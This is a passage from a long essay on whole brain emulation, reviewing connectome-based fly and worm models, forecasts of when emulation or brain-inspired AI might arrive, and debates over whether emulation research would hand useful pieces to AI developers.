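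Lappalainen and colleagues' network needed both the detailed wiring and the task to predict well. When they kept the wiring but chose the 734 numbers at random instead of training them on the task, the network still got the preferences for bright and dark mostly right, but did badly on the direction of motion. When they kept the task but specified only which types of neuron connect to each other, the network's predictions were poor.

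So unlike Shiu's, these models required someone to know what the circuit computes. In Marr's terms, the researchers supplied the computational level and used training to find the algorithm. This works for motion detection because biologists have studied it for decades, but for most brain circuits, nobody could specify a task to train on.

Knowing the task may not be enough either. One kind of T4 neuron detects upward motion. Some of the fifty models got this right, others made it detect downward motion, and a third group gave it no preferred direction. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group beat the group with the direction backwards by less than half a per cent. A small change to the task or the film clips might have put a wrong group first. Measuring the neuron's preferred direction in a real fly immediately shows which group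 is correct, and also which models have two of the neurons feeding into T4 right.

Cowley and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, relied on behaviour instead of wiring. They silenced more than a dozen types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and recorded how the males courted females. They then trained an artificial network to predict the males' behaviour. When the data came from flies with a silenced type of neuron, they switched off the corresponding unit. This forced each unit to affect behaviour as the real neurons do. Earlier research had suggested that each type of neuron detects one feature and drives one behaviour, but in the trained network courtship depended on combinations of types. The researchers learned this from the model after they had built it. However, only one layer of the network corresponds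 to real neurons, and the rest only imitates the fly's behaviour.

Researchers can also study a connectome directly to work out what a circuit is for. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) examined the connections of six types of neuron in the fly's visual system and predicted that they help the fly see shapes by detecting which way edges slope, a prediction left for other researchers to test. This shows that data collected for copying brains can be just as useful to theorists, so a copying project may lead to understanding before it produces a working copy.

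### Flies in simulated bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that Shiu had joined, showed a simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae, controlled by a model with all 139,255 neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure probably comes from Shiu's earlier paper, where it is the share of correct predictions about neurons in the feeding and grooming circuits. It doesn't measure how well the simulated fly walks. The synapses in Eon's model don't change, so the fly can't remember anything.

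It is also unclear how much of the walking comes from the connectome. Those 139,255 neurons are all in the brain, but a fly's ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, controls its leg muscles. Something other than the brain's wiring therefore had to turn the model's output into steps. Such a component can produce complex behavior without a connectome. NeuroMechFly, a widely used simulated fly body, can walk, groom and fly using controllers that its developers wrote.

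In 2026 the Janelia research campus and Google filled this gap by releasing the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons across the brain and nerve cord. Within days, people posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber, exploring Minecraft and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations didn't run all the way from the senses through the connectome to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible network trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior.

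*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes one of the more careful hobby projects, which runs the male connectome with Shiu's parameters and connects it to a webcam and a small walking machine. The model gets feedback from the machine's motion sensors, which some of the other demonstrations lack. But its designer had to build the model's input and output by hand. Ordinary software calculates the motion in the webcam picture and sends the result to T4 and T5, the neurons that would calculate it in a real fly. The designer could do this only because other people had already discovered what T4 and T5 compute. For the output, a program reduces the activity of the leg motor neurons to two speeds, one for each side of the machine, so the connectome doesn't have to coordinate six legs.

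Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how misleading a realistic walk can be. They used a worm's connectome to control a simulated fly's body. Sensors in the fly's legs fed the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, regardless of what each neuron normally responds to. They trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies.

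The creature walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. All the learning had taken place in the artificial network. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, and that we can learn nothing about either animal from the experiment.

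They don't think embodied models are hopeless, but they want builders to connect the connectome's inputs and outputs to the right sensors and muscles, which will require identifying thousands of the fly's sensory and motor neurons. Some of the same researchers also worked on a 2025 study by Pugliese and colleagues, which simulated the wiring and found a circuit that produces the rhythm of walking. If that result holds up, the connectome may generate part of the fly's walking after all.

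Builders could find out how much the connectome contributes by repeating Shiu's shuffling test on a simulated fly with a body. They would scramble the connectome, retrain any networks that connect it to the body, and see whether the fly still walks. The worm-brained fly would almost certainly still walk, so its walking would not be evidence that the wiring matters. Shiu's feeding model failed when its wiring was scrambled. It had no trained network that could compensate, because the map included both the taste neurons and the motor neuron.

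### Missing understanding or missing measurements?

| Attempt | What went in | What it reproduced | When understanding came |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenWorm and BAAIWorm | Wiring, models of neurons, a simulated body | A few movements, often inaccurately | Partly before |
| Randi and colleagues' measured worm | Responses to stimulating single neurons | Which neurons are active together | Not needed for the model |
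| Shiu and colleagues | Wiring, neurotransmitters, one fitted number | Parts of feeding and grooming | Inputs and outputs before, some explanations after |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Wiring and a motion task | Responses of many visual neurons | The task before, the method known from earlier experiments |
| Cowley and colleagues | Behaviour of flies with silenced neurons | Courtship movements | After |
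| Eon Systems' fly | Brain wiring and a simulated body | Walking, turning and grooming, from an uncertain mix of sources | Partly before |
| Brunton and colleagues' sphinx | Worm wiring, a fly's body, a trained network | Realistic fly walking | Never |

Attempts to emulate the worm may have failed either because people don't understand it well enough, or because they do but lacked the measurements needed to copy it.

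Research so far suggests that modellers mainly lack measurements. The worm's wiring diagram left out neuropeptides, which carry a good deal of its fast signalling. Randi and colleagues began to fill this gap in component knowledge without a theory of how the worm decides where to go. Shiu's fly model went wrong for a similar reason. Zanichelli and colleagues also point out that datasets with both the wiring and the activity of the same animal are exceptionally rare, so modellers usually have to combine data from different animals.

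A critic could answer that biologists have had the worm's wiring for forty years and are still discovering what else to measure. Even without most of its neuropeptide signals, the worm didn't behave as the wiring predicted, and nobody has a complete list of what else affects its behavior. The fly models succeeded where researchers already knew which neurons were the inputs and outputs, or what the circuit was for. This criticism is fair, but researchers can know that a neuron detects sugar without knowing how the brain decides to eat.

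The fly and worm results also differ less than they seem to. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits, while Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be in thousands of pairs of neurons throughout the head. The worm's wiring also did fairly well on the easier question of which pairs would respond more strongly. The fly model might do as badly as the worm model if it were tested across the whole brain.

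Carrying out Haspel's programme would help decide between the two explanations. Researchers would fit each model neuron only to its own inputs and outputs, and never adjust the model to make the worm behave properly. They would also measure separately how the muscles respond, so that no trained network could produce the worm's behaviour. If the simulated worm then crawled, fed and learned to avoid a smell as real worms do, only measurements had been missing.

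If the emulated worm failed, the cause could still be something nobody had thought to measure. Two teams could then try to repair the emulation. The first would know nothing about what the circuits are for and would always investigate whichever neuron the model predicted worst. The second could use everything biologists know about how worms find food, escape and learn. If both teams succeeded after a similar number of experiments, understanding would be convenient but not necessary. If only the second team got the emulation to work, Byrnes would be right that builders have to understand a brain before they can copy it.

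## Which would come first: understanding, emulation or AI built on brain principles?

The order depends on how much understanding emulation and neuromorphic AI each require, and on when the brain scan and knowledge of the brain's components are ready. Emulation might come first even if its builders have to understand the brain before they can copy it. If they need almost no understanding, slow scanning could still delay emulation until after neuromorphic AI.

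### Two thresholds

Suppose we could score the world's algorithmic understanding of the human brain from 0 to 100, with 100 for a full explanation. Emulation needs a score of at least E, and neuromorphic AI needs at least N. Emulation also needs a scan and component knowledge, so it has to wait for whichever comes last:

emulation = latest of (scan ready, component knowledge ready, score reaches E)

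neuromorphic AI = year the score reaches N

The dates in this example are invented. The score is 20 in 2030 and rises by one point a year, so a full explanation arrives in 2110. N is 40, so neuromorphic AI arrives in 2050. Each column sets E to match one person's view, though none of the three has proposed these numbers.

| | Hanson | Koene | Byrnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding that emulation needs (E) | 5 | 35 | 70 |
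| Score reaches E | Before 2030 | 2045 | 2080 |
| Scan ready | 2040 | 2070 | 2040 |
| Component knowledge ready | 2045 | 2060 | 2060 |
| Emulation arrives | 2045 | 2070 | 2080 |
| Neuromorphic AI arrives | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |

In Hanson's column, builders need to know little beyond how the brain's components work, and emulation comes first by five years. Koene thinks builders need to understand a lot about brains to test their models. In his column, they have that understanding by 2045 but wait another 25 years for the scan, and neuromorphic AI arrives in the meantime. In Byrnes's column, the scan is available 40 years before anyone understands the brain well enough to use it.

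If E is greater than N, emulation can't come first, however fast anyone scans. If E is smaller than N, emulation can come first but might not. If the scan in Hanson's column happened in 2060 instead of 2040, neuromorphic AI would arrive ten years before emulation, even though E would still be only 5. So even proof that emulation needs no algorithmic understanding wouldn't show that it would come first.

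A single score is a simplification, because people can understand one part of the brain and not another. Knowing how the cortex learns might be enough for neuromorphic AI, even if no one knew how the brainstem produces hunger. N can also fall over time. As Eth points out, engineers who don't know how the brain does something can fill the gap with an algorithm of their own. Emulation builders can't do that often, because the result would no longer be a copy of a brain.

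### Bostrom's spillover forecast

Bostrom predicted in 2014 that emulation work would lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. In the same article for The Conversation, he wrote that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". The two claims are compatible if neuromorphic AI, like emulation, requires little further understanding of the brain. Bostrom noted that we already know the brain is a neural network that learns from reinforcement and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. He thought a few more principles might be enough for somebody to build a neuromorphic AI, while emulation builders would still be slicing and imaging brains.

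According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he also expected that even if emulation came first, a second transition would follow, from emulations to AI. He thought promoting emulation made more sense if you were pessimistic about people learning to control AI and not very worried about neuromorphic AI.

Participants at a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, had already reached a similar view. They thought neuromorphic AI was likely to come before emulation, and their best guess was that people shouldn't speed up emulation technology. The deciding reason was that faster work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner. They offered this advice tentatively and admitted that their poll of themselves was flawed.

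One reader of the workshop's report objected that knowing how neurons work is far from enough to build a mind out of them. People have understood transistors since the mid-twentieth century, but they didn't learn from that how to write an intelligent program. By this reasoning, emulation builders could learn everything about neurons and get no closer to neuromorphic AI.

Another reader replied that the comparison is unfair because evolution has already adapted neurons for building intelligence, and we have a working example of how to connect them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably emulate those long before the whole brain.

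The objection is right that knowing a system's components isn't enough to understand its algorithms, as the copied 6502 chip showed. But besides describing neurons, an emulation project would also produce working models of circuits, which researchers could take apart and study. The workshop's forecast depends on how much they would learn that way before the whole brain emulation was ready.

According to Foresight Institute's page on its 2023 workshop, some people had begun to reconsider speeding up emulation because they expected human-level AI sooner. In earlier discussions, people had worried that the neuroscience behind emulation would help AI developers without making AI safer, but they had reached no consensus.

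### Is a learning algorithm simpler than the brain that runs it?

Byrnes gives the most detailed argument that neuromorphic AI needs less than emulation does. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he distinguishes what a circuit does from how it does it. Biologists have studied the crab's stomach circuit for decades and still can't fully explain how its few dozen neurons produce their rhythms, but Byrnes says that if an AI needed a rhythm, he could write one in a single line of code.

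Byrnes expects evolution to produce mechanisms that nobody would design. His example is a circuit that the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved on a programmable chip in the 1990s by repeatedly testing random variations and keeping the best. It worked with only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. The circuit didn't always use its transistors as on/off switches, it seemed to rely on stray electrical effects between components, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Byrnes suspects that neurons have dozens of similar side effects and that evolution has put some of them to use.

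He argues that the useful part of what a circuit does should be much simpler, because a brain helps an animal survive by exploiting regularities in the world, and people can describe those regularities. He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he thinks is a fairly uniform learning machine that builds a predictive model and uses it to choose rewarding actions. In his view, anything it does to learn better should have an explanation that a programmer could turn into code.

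This leads Byrnes to the odd conclusion that human intelligence may be easier to understand than a worm with 100 neurons. Researchers know which human abilities they want to explain, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. But any detail of a worm's neuron might be an accident, or might help the worm survive something that happens once in five generations.

He is less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks most human instincts reside. An instinct could have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situations and harmed them in 499 others. Evolution would keep it, but there would be no simple explanation of what it computes.

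Byrnes calls his optimism about the neocortex a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and notes that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He thinks they mean explaining every calculation and how neurons carry it out, which he agrees could take that long.

Much of this argument is about component knowledge. A strange side effect in a neuron is a fact about how a part behaves, and a modeller could include it without knowing what the circuit is for. The argument is therefore a reason to expect component knowledge late, but it doesn't show that E is greater than N. If we returned E to 5 in the invented example and moved component knowledge to 2080, neuromorphic AI would still come first by 30 years.

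Byrnes needs a further step to show that E is high too, and he supplies it in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He says it is hopeless to measure and simulate everything inside every cell, so builders have to separate the essential parts from the rest, and can't do that without understanding. This last claim is too strong, because experimenters can screen for what matters by removing one thing at a time. But if neurons have as many side effects as he suspects, screening could take so long that people would get the understanding first anyway.

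In the same article he says that if someone had already mapped a complete human connectome when researchers worked out the brain's algorithms, the race between emulation and other brain-like AI could be "close to a tie". With good secrecy and luck, people might have emulations for a few years before they had any other brain-like AI.

He also lists reasons why emulation could still take years longer:

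- The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from the way neurons run them. An AI developer could ignore this, but an emulation builder would have to translate a person's memories from one form to the other, perhaps with losses.
- Researchers might understand most of the algorithms but not all. They could then build an AI with artificial parts in the gaps, while an emulation would have to wait.
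- The scan might lack something the emulation needs, such as information stored in gene activity.
- An adult's brain has learned to control one particular body, and might adapt badly to a simulated one.

In 2021 Byrnes guessed that emulation was about a century away, adding "although really who knows". He wouldn't rule out AI based on the brain's algorithms in 20 or 30 years.

### Can money buy a scan sooner than an insight?

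Supporters of emulation can reply that funding can buy more microscopes but can't guarantee a theoretical insight. If so, a well-funded project could finish the scan and the measurements before theorists understood how brains compute.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, similarly distinguished scanning from neuroscience. He treated scanning as engineering that might take about ten years once serious work began. He considered the neuroscience much harder to predict, because it depends partly on luck and on whether researchers happen to choose methods that suit the problem. Past projects don't help much to predict it, since nobody will know which ones are comparable until they know what kind of problem it is.

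Scanning prices have fallen. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the traced neurons by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts the hand correction by a factor of about 80, according to Schons. At that rate the correction would cost roughly $90 million to $260 million. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio, a non-profit that labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins to make it easier to trace, hopes to deliver the whole mouse connectome in five years for $100 million.

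A human brain would be harder to image, but the work can be divided among many microscopes. With the expansion method that Tavakoli and colleagues used on mouse tissue, one microscope would need about 900,000 years. Existing microscopes with faster optics might reduce this to 16,000 years, though nobody has yet made them work at the necessary resolution. A project with 16,000 of these faster microscopes could then finish imaging in a year, for perhaps $4 billion, and one with 64,000 could finish in three months. The chemical preparation would still take several weeks, regardless of budget.

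Those figures exclude the cost of tracing the neurons. Correcting the traces for a single mouse neuron costs about $1,000. To map a human brain for around a billion dollars, Schons says, the whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron. Since 1986, the cost per neuron in small animals has fallen from about $16,500 to $100, a factor of 165. Going from $1,000 to one cent would require a drop by a factor of 100,000, which will take new ideas in scanning as well as money.

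Hopes for connectomes have already fallen. In 2023, after talking to someone in the field, Byrnes thought it was not crazy to hope for a complete primate connectome in the 2020s. The main American programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

Learning how the brain's components work takes more than money. A laboratory can pay for a million experiments on cultured neurons, but it still has to decide what to vary in each one and wait for the neurons to mature. Eth doubts that scans and experiments in dishes could ever supply enough detail for emulation. He thinks it will require nanoscale probes, tiny sensors that nobody has built yet, to record what happens inside synapses throughout a living brain. Neuromorphic AI can probably do without the probes, so he expects it to come first if the rest of neuroscience gets far ahead of probe development. The probes would also help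 theorists, but Eth thinks they would help emulation more.

The claim that money can't buy insight has also become weaker. By 2025 deep learning was solving scientific problems that had stumped people for decades, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Theorists can now pay for that kind of help, unlike the theorists Sandberg had in mind.

Neuroscience is harder to speed up than mathematics, though. A computer can check a proof, but researchers have to test a theory of the hippocampus on animals. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps of an emulation project enormously and others hardly at all, because much of the work is physical and each step depends on the one before. Suppose a project would take 20 years, 15 of them spent tracing neurons, writing code and analysing data. If AI did all of that instantly, the project would still take five years.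 Theorists who need experiments face the same limit, but someone who only wants an idea to try in an AI program can test it on a computer straight away. So AI probably helps the development of neuromorphic AI more than it helps emulation.

### Emulation first, understanding afterwards

If emulation did come first, it could be the best experimental tool neuroscience has ever had. Researchers could manipulate an emulation as easily as any other program, while its workings would be those of a real nervous system. Schons quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," and sees this use in research as one of the main reasons to build an emulation.

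An experimenter could record every neuron in an emulated brain at once, return the brain to exactly the same state and try again with one thing changed. Stimulating every group of three neurons would take more than four years in a living worm, but under two days with a thousand emulated copies running at natural speed.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale, when Shiu and colleagues examined their fly model to find out why it made one of its correct predictions. Jonas and Kording's study of the 6502 microprocessor suggests that full access to a working copy may not bring insight. But they applied standard methods to a few seconds of activity, and researchers with an emulation would have years to invent better ones.

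A laboratory of this kind would probably open long before anyone emulated a human, because builders would start with animals. A simple model of a mouse brain would need about 20 graphics processors, which would cost a researcher $40 an hour at $2 per processor.

Byrnes thinks that a small patch of cortex does much the same calculation in a rat as in a human, and that humans have more cortex, with different connections between regions. If he is right, it would be harder for human emulation to come first, because an emulated mouse could teach researchers most of what they need to know about how the human cortex learns.

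In Hanson's column of the invented example, human emulation arrives in 2045 and neuromorphic AI in 2050. Suppose builders emulate a mouse in 2035, when the score for understanding is 25, and experiments on the copy double the rate of progress to two points a year. The score then reaches 40, the level neuromorphic AI requires, in mid-2042, and neuromorphic AI arrives more than two years before human emulation. That level of understanding would come after the first emulation of a mammal but before the first emulation of a person.

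The effect would be smaller if an emulated mouse were no easier to explain than a real one, or if builders went from mice to humans very quickly. But builders would need time to test the method before they scanned anyone.

### What the forecasts say

Sandberg's 2014 model is the best-known attempt to estimate when emulation will arrive. He assumed that emulation needs four things: enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. He gave each a range of possible values, drew from those ranges at random 100,000 times, and recorded when the last requirement was met in each round. Of the rounds that produced an emulation, a quarter did so by 2053, half by 2064 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040.

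These figures assume that emulation will eventually arrive. People who quote the 50% chance by 2064 often leave out this condition. Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely his own guesses.

He also recorded which requirement came last. The answer depended heavily on which historical data he used to predict the growth of computing power.

| What arrived last | Main data set | Alternative data set |
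| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% |

Sandberg thought it mattered whether computing power or neuroscience was the last obstacle, because computing power grows visibly. If computing power were last, people would see working animal emulations years before human ones. If neuroscience were last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after decades in which outsiders saw no progress. By then, computers might be powerful enough to run a huge number of copies at once.

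Computing power now looks less likely to be the last requirement met for brain emulation, at least if simple model neurons are enough. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics processors, a small fraction of the tens of millions used for AI. The simulation would run slowly, though, because the processors would spend most of their time moving data. Modelling ion channels in the detail that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed would take 10²² operations per second, probably more than all the world's AI processors could deliver together.

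Schons gave newer estimates, which he described as optimistic.

| Target | When | Cost | If it goes less well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's | In three to eight years | About $100 million | No estimate |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost and ten years later |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost and 20 to 50 years later |

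The mouse and human dates depend on first emulating a small brain, which nobody has done. They are also dates for emulating generic brains. Schons considers emulating a particular person, with their memories and character, even more speculative and gives no date for it.

His range for a generic human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to almost 2100, which includes the middle half of Sandberg's forecast, 2053 to 2080. The forecast dates have not moved much closer despite more than a decade of progress in scanning.

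### AI that doesn't need the brain

AI is well ahead of both understanding and emulation, but companies built today's AI mostly without studying brains. Its artificial neurons descend from a simplified account of real neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the account is "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems, but AI developers still got a long way with it.

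Since then, ideas have often passed from AI to neuroscience. In the 1980s the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, a method in which a program learns from the difference between one prediction of reward and the next. He drew on mathematics and psychologists' studies of animal learning, not on recordings of neurons. Nearly a decade later, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal much the same kind of difference. Neuroscientists could recognise what those neurons were doing because the algorithm already existed.

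Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he expected language models to level off before they could radically transform the world. By late 2026 they were far more capable and still improving.

His argument about human intelligence has held up better than that forecast. He said that conversation and invention are easier to reproduce than a worm's nervous system because people know what they are aiming for. There is still no convincing digital worm, while AI developers have trained programs to do a good deal of both conversation and invention. But they did so without working out how the neocortex learns.

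AI developers may already need almost no further ideas from the brain. If ordinary AI lacks only one or two abilities, such as learning as much as a person does from as few examples, developers might borrow a single idea from the brain and invent the rest, or they might borrow nothing. Either way, emulation would have to arrive very soon to come first, and no forecast above puts a human emulation before the 2040s.

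AI research also has far more resources than brain emulation. Companies spend roughly $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research. Only a few hundred people work on brain emulation, and their funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars.

The likeliest order is therefore that AI able to do most scientific work comes first and then helps to build emulations. It could trace neurons and design experiments almost at once, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and tissue to soak. A rough schedule for a project with some $10 billion of equipment might look like this:

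| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Learn the update rules from cultured neurons and simulations | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan a mouse, emulate it and check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

These steps take 7 to 20 months if done one after another. That estimate allows for very few failures. Careful builders would also want to try the method on monkeys and watch the copies long enough to catch faults that develop slowly, so several years seems more realistic.

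AI might also supply the understanding. If an AI worked out how the hippocampus stores memories and used this to repair an emulation, the project would have needed a high E, but humans might not have reached it. Whether that counts as emulation without understanding depends on whether we count the AI's understanding. The arguments of Koene and Byrnes would apply to the AI too, since it would also have to decide what to measure and how to test the result.

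Early emulations would be expensive workers. A human emulation running on 20,000 processors at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. At five times natural speed, the most it might reach, each hour of the person's thinking would cost $8,000. An experienced professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, so Hanson's economy of emulated workers would need the price of emulation to fall at least fortyfold. AI that could do the same jobs would probably be getting cheaper too.

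Emulation could still come first if something stopped AI. Byrnes thinks a huge, perfectly secret project could in principle succeed if it had unlimited time before anyone built human-level AI in another way. An international ban on more advanced AI might give builders that time. The ban would have to last about 20 years on Schons's optimistic dates, and it would also have to cover neuromorphic AI, including any produced by the emulation project.

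## Would a copying project reveal less to AI developers?

Some people want brain emulation because they are afraid of AI. Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, wrote in the foreword to Rao's workshop report that speeding up emulation might make AI less dangerous by producing human-like software that shares our values. This would backfire if the research helped others build neuromorphic AI first. Copying seems to avoid this problem, since a team that never learns how the brain computes should have little to reveal.

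Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Copying a brain takes little algorithmic understanding.
2. So a copying project produces little algorithmic understanding.
3. Algorithmic understanding is the only thing AI developers could use from the project.
4. So the project gives AI developers little they can use.

Koene and Byrnes reject step 1. But even if step 1 is true, step 2 doesn't follow, because people often learn things they didn't need. Shirriff could have run the Sinclair calculator's program without knowing how it finds a sine, but he worked that out once he had the program. Step 3 is also doubtful. AI companies already sell networks whose inner workings they can't explain, so they could presumably use a piece of a brain they can't explain either.

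### A file that runs one person

Byrnes describes the ideal outcome of copying in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. The result would be a file that perfectly simulates one very smart, kind adult and can do nothing else. Changing parts of it at random would mostly just break it, and nobody could turn it into a different kind of mind. Its owners could run many fast copies of this person and give them plenty of time to work out how to build AI that does what people want.

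An emulation built on understanding could do the same work, but it would be easier to misuse. Someone could take its readable learning algorithms, leave out the person's memories and train a new mind. That mind might have ten times as many neurons in its cortex and a drive to maximise a company's share price instead of the usual human drives. The original team might never do this, but Byrnes expects that others would if the team published its methods.

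Byrnes says he wishes an opaque file were possible, but he doesn't think anyone can make one without understanding the brain. A reader suggested having an advanced AI work out how the brain works and scramble the finished emulation so that nobody could read it, then deleting the AI. That might produce an opaque file, but anyone with an equally good AI could repeat the work and skip the scrambling.

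In any case, a neuron-by-neuron copy would be quite different from Byrnes's file. It would list every neuron's position and connections, so you could cut out a patch of cortex, duplicate it or disconnect the regions that produce hunger and fear. The copy also wouldn't break easily. Changing one synapse among more than 100 trillion would make no noticeable difference, and people survive strokes that kill millions of neurons. Hanson relies on this robustness when he argues that a slightly inaccurate copy would still work. If he's right, a slightly altered copy would work too, so someone could try thousands of alterations and keep the useful ones.

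Builders could encrypt the emulation file, but that would protect only that copy. A rival who knew how they scanned the brain and which update rules they used could make another.

### Why partial brain emulations would come first

The fullest case against emulation research comes from the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on the forum LessWrong as TsviBT. In a 2026 essay, he argued that this research does more harm than good by default. He would welcome a finished human emulation, which could make itself more intelligent and then help stop AI from wiping out humanity. He accepts that this much power might corrupt the emulation, but thinks the risk would probably be worth taking. But he worries about the research leading up to it. He wrote that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be "quite bad", and that most projects that make progress will end up in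 that range.

Along the way, researchers would make partial brain emulations. Benson-Tilsen uses the term for a working model of anything that makes human brains powerful, even a single neuron if the model stays accurate for long enough. The term also covers the tools and knowledge needed to make such a model. To avoid this stage, researchers would have to spend almost the whole project designing a scanner without collecting any data, then get everything at once. He thinks scans and cell models are far more likely to improve gradually.

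They will also improve unevenly. Some brain regions are harder to reach than others, some cell types are rare, and slow processes are harder to study than fast ones. Builders might therefore have a good model of the cortex before they can model some rare cells deep in the brain. Those cells could be essential to a sane and decent person, but an AI developer might not need them. The developer could enlarge the cortex model and train it to do useful work, which Benson-Tilsen thinks is much easier than making it human.

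Copying doesn't avoid this problem, because a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and could probably do so years earlier. This is the most convincing step in his argument. Researchers have already mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, while a map of the whole mouse brain is still years away. This is the order he expects, although the existing map isn't a running copy.

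### Could a project copy everything or nothing?

Benson-Tilsen considers a project that tries to avoid partial emulations. Its members would refuse to extract algorithms or model small pieces of the brain. If they couldn't make a complete copy, they would disband and publish nothing. He grants that this could work for someone with a machine that recorded every atom in a brain and a computer that could simulate them all.

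He thinks a real project would fail if it kept to these rules, though he admits he gives little argument for this. Emulation researchers' proposed plans support him. Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues, and Schons would all start with small systems or small pieces of brain, so they would deliberately produce partial brain emulations, or the data for them.

A project could make partial emulations and keep them secret, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that the secrecy would last. Researchers change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Outsiders who learn only that something is possible may find their own way to do it. Schons describes a field scattered across academic laboratories, so a secret project would have to recruit people who are used to publishing. It would also need thousands of microscopes, and the suppliers would notice the order.

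Benson-Tilsen says that he isn't a neuroscientist, that he formed most of these opinions recently and that he hasn't tried very hard to find a plan that escapes his objections. He also allows for exceptions. The company Flourish, for example, has $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm. If it or a similar company had already found the algorithm but hadn't yet built a dangerous AI, an emulation project would have little left to reveal, and it might make sense to race to finish an emulation.

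### Would AI developers want the pieces?

A reader of the essay objected that AI companies are improving their systems very quickly without help from brains. The reader argued that the companies will build superintelligence anyway unless governments ban advanced AI, in which case leaks won't matter.

Benson-Tilsen replied that anyone who hopes an emulation will save humanity must think it could do something that AI can't yet do. Before such a project succeeded, its researchers would have worked out how to put that ability into a computer, and AI developers could take it. A ban would also be harder to maintain if emulation researchers kept producing new learning algorithms.

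The second reply matters because emulation would also be most useful during a ban. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. It finds that funding emulation now would be useful mainly if a global moratorium gave the technology time to mature. But during a moratorium, a leak from emulation research could be one of the few sources of progress in AI.

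The same reader pointed out that developers can already see every activation inside a language model, and this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. The reader asked why an emulated brain would be any different. Benson-Tilsen answered that developers wouldn't need a theory, because they could use the copied tissue as an ingredient and train it. An emulated mouse might be harmless by itself, but someone could multiply its cortex many times over and train the result.

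Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's motion detectors shows that people can train a network with copied wiring. However, the researchers built it to match a fly rather than to outperform other software, so it doesn't show that AI developers would gain much.

How much AI developers would gain from a copying project depends on whether the brain has something ordinary AI lacks. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, still held in December that the cortex's learning algorithm is more powerful than language models. If so, even a small piece of working cortex could be very valuable to them. But ordinary AI may reach the same abilities before anyone has such a piece to steal.

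### A frozen copy

A copying project might reveal less to AI developers if its emulation left out learning. Its builders would model the brain's fast electrical activity and ignore the slower chemistry that changes synapses and turns genes on and off. They would get a copy of a person without finding out how the brain learns.

Benson-Tilsen thinks such a copy might behave like the person for 30 seconds but would go wrong within ten minutes. It couldn't form new concepts or long-term memories. He guesses that a copy that lasted a minute would be about as useful as the language models we already have. Byrnes agrees that a rough emulation isn't dangerous if it can't work out anything new.

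Another participant in the discussion asked whether many short-lived copies could work together, each solving a small part of a problem and passing on its result. Benson-Tilsen then guessed, with little confidence, how long the copies would have to last for a large team to get humanity out of danger within five years. The middle column of the table lists the slowest brain processes that copies of each kind would probably need.

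| How long each copy lasts | What builders would have to model | Benson-Tilsen's guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 30 minutes | Brief changes in synapses, and the start of lasting ones | Very doubtful |
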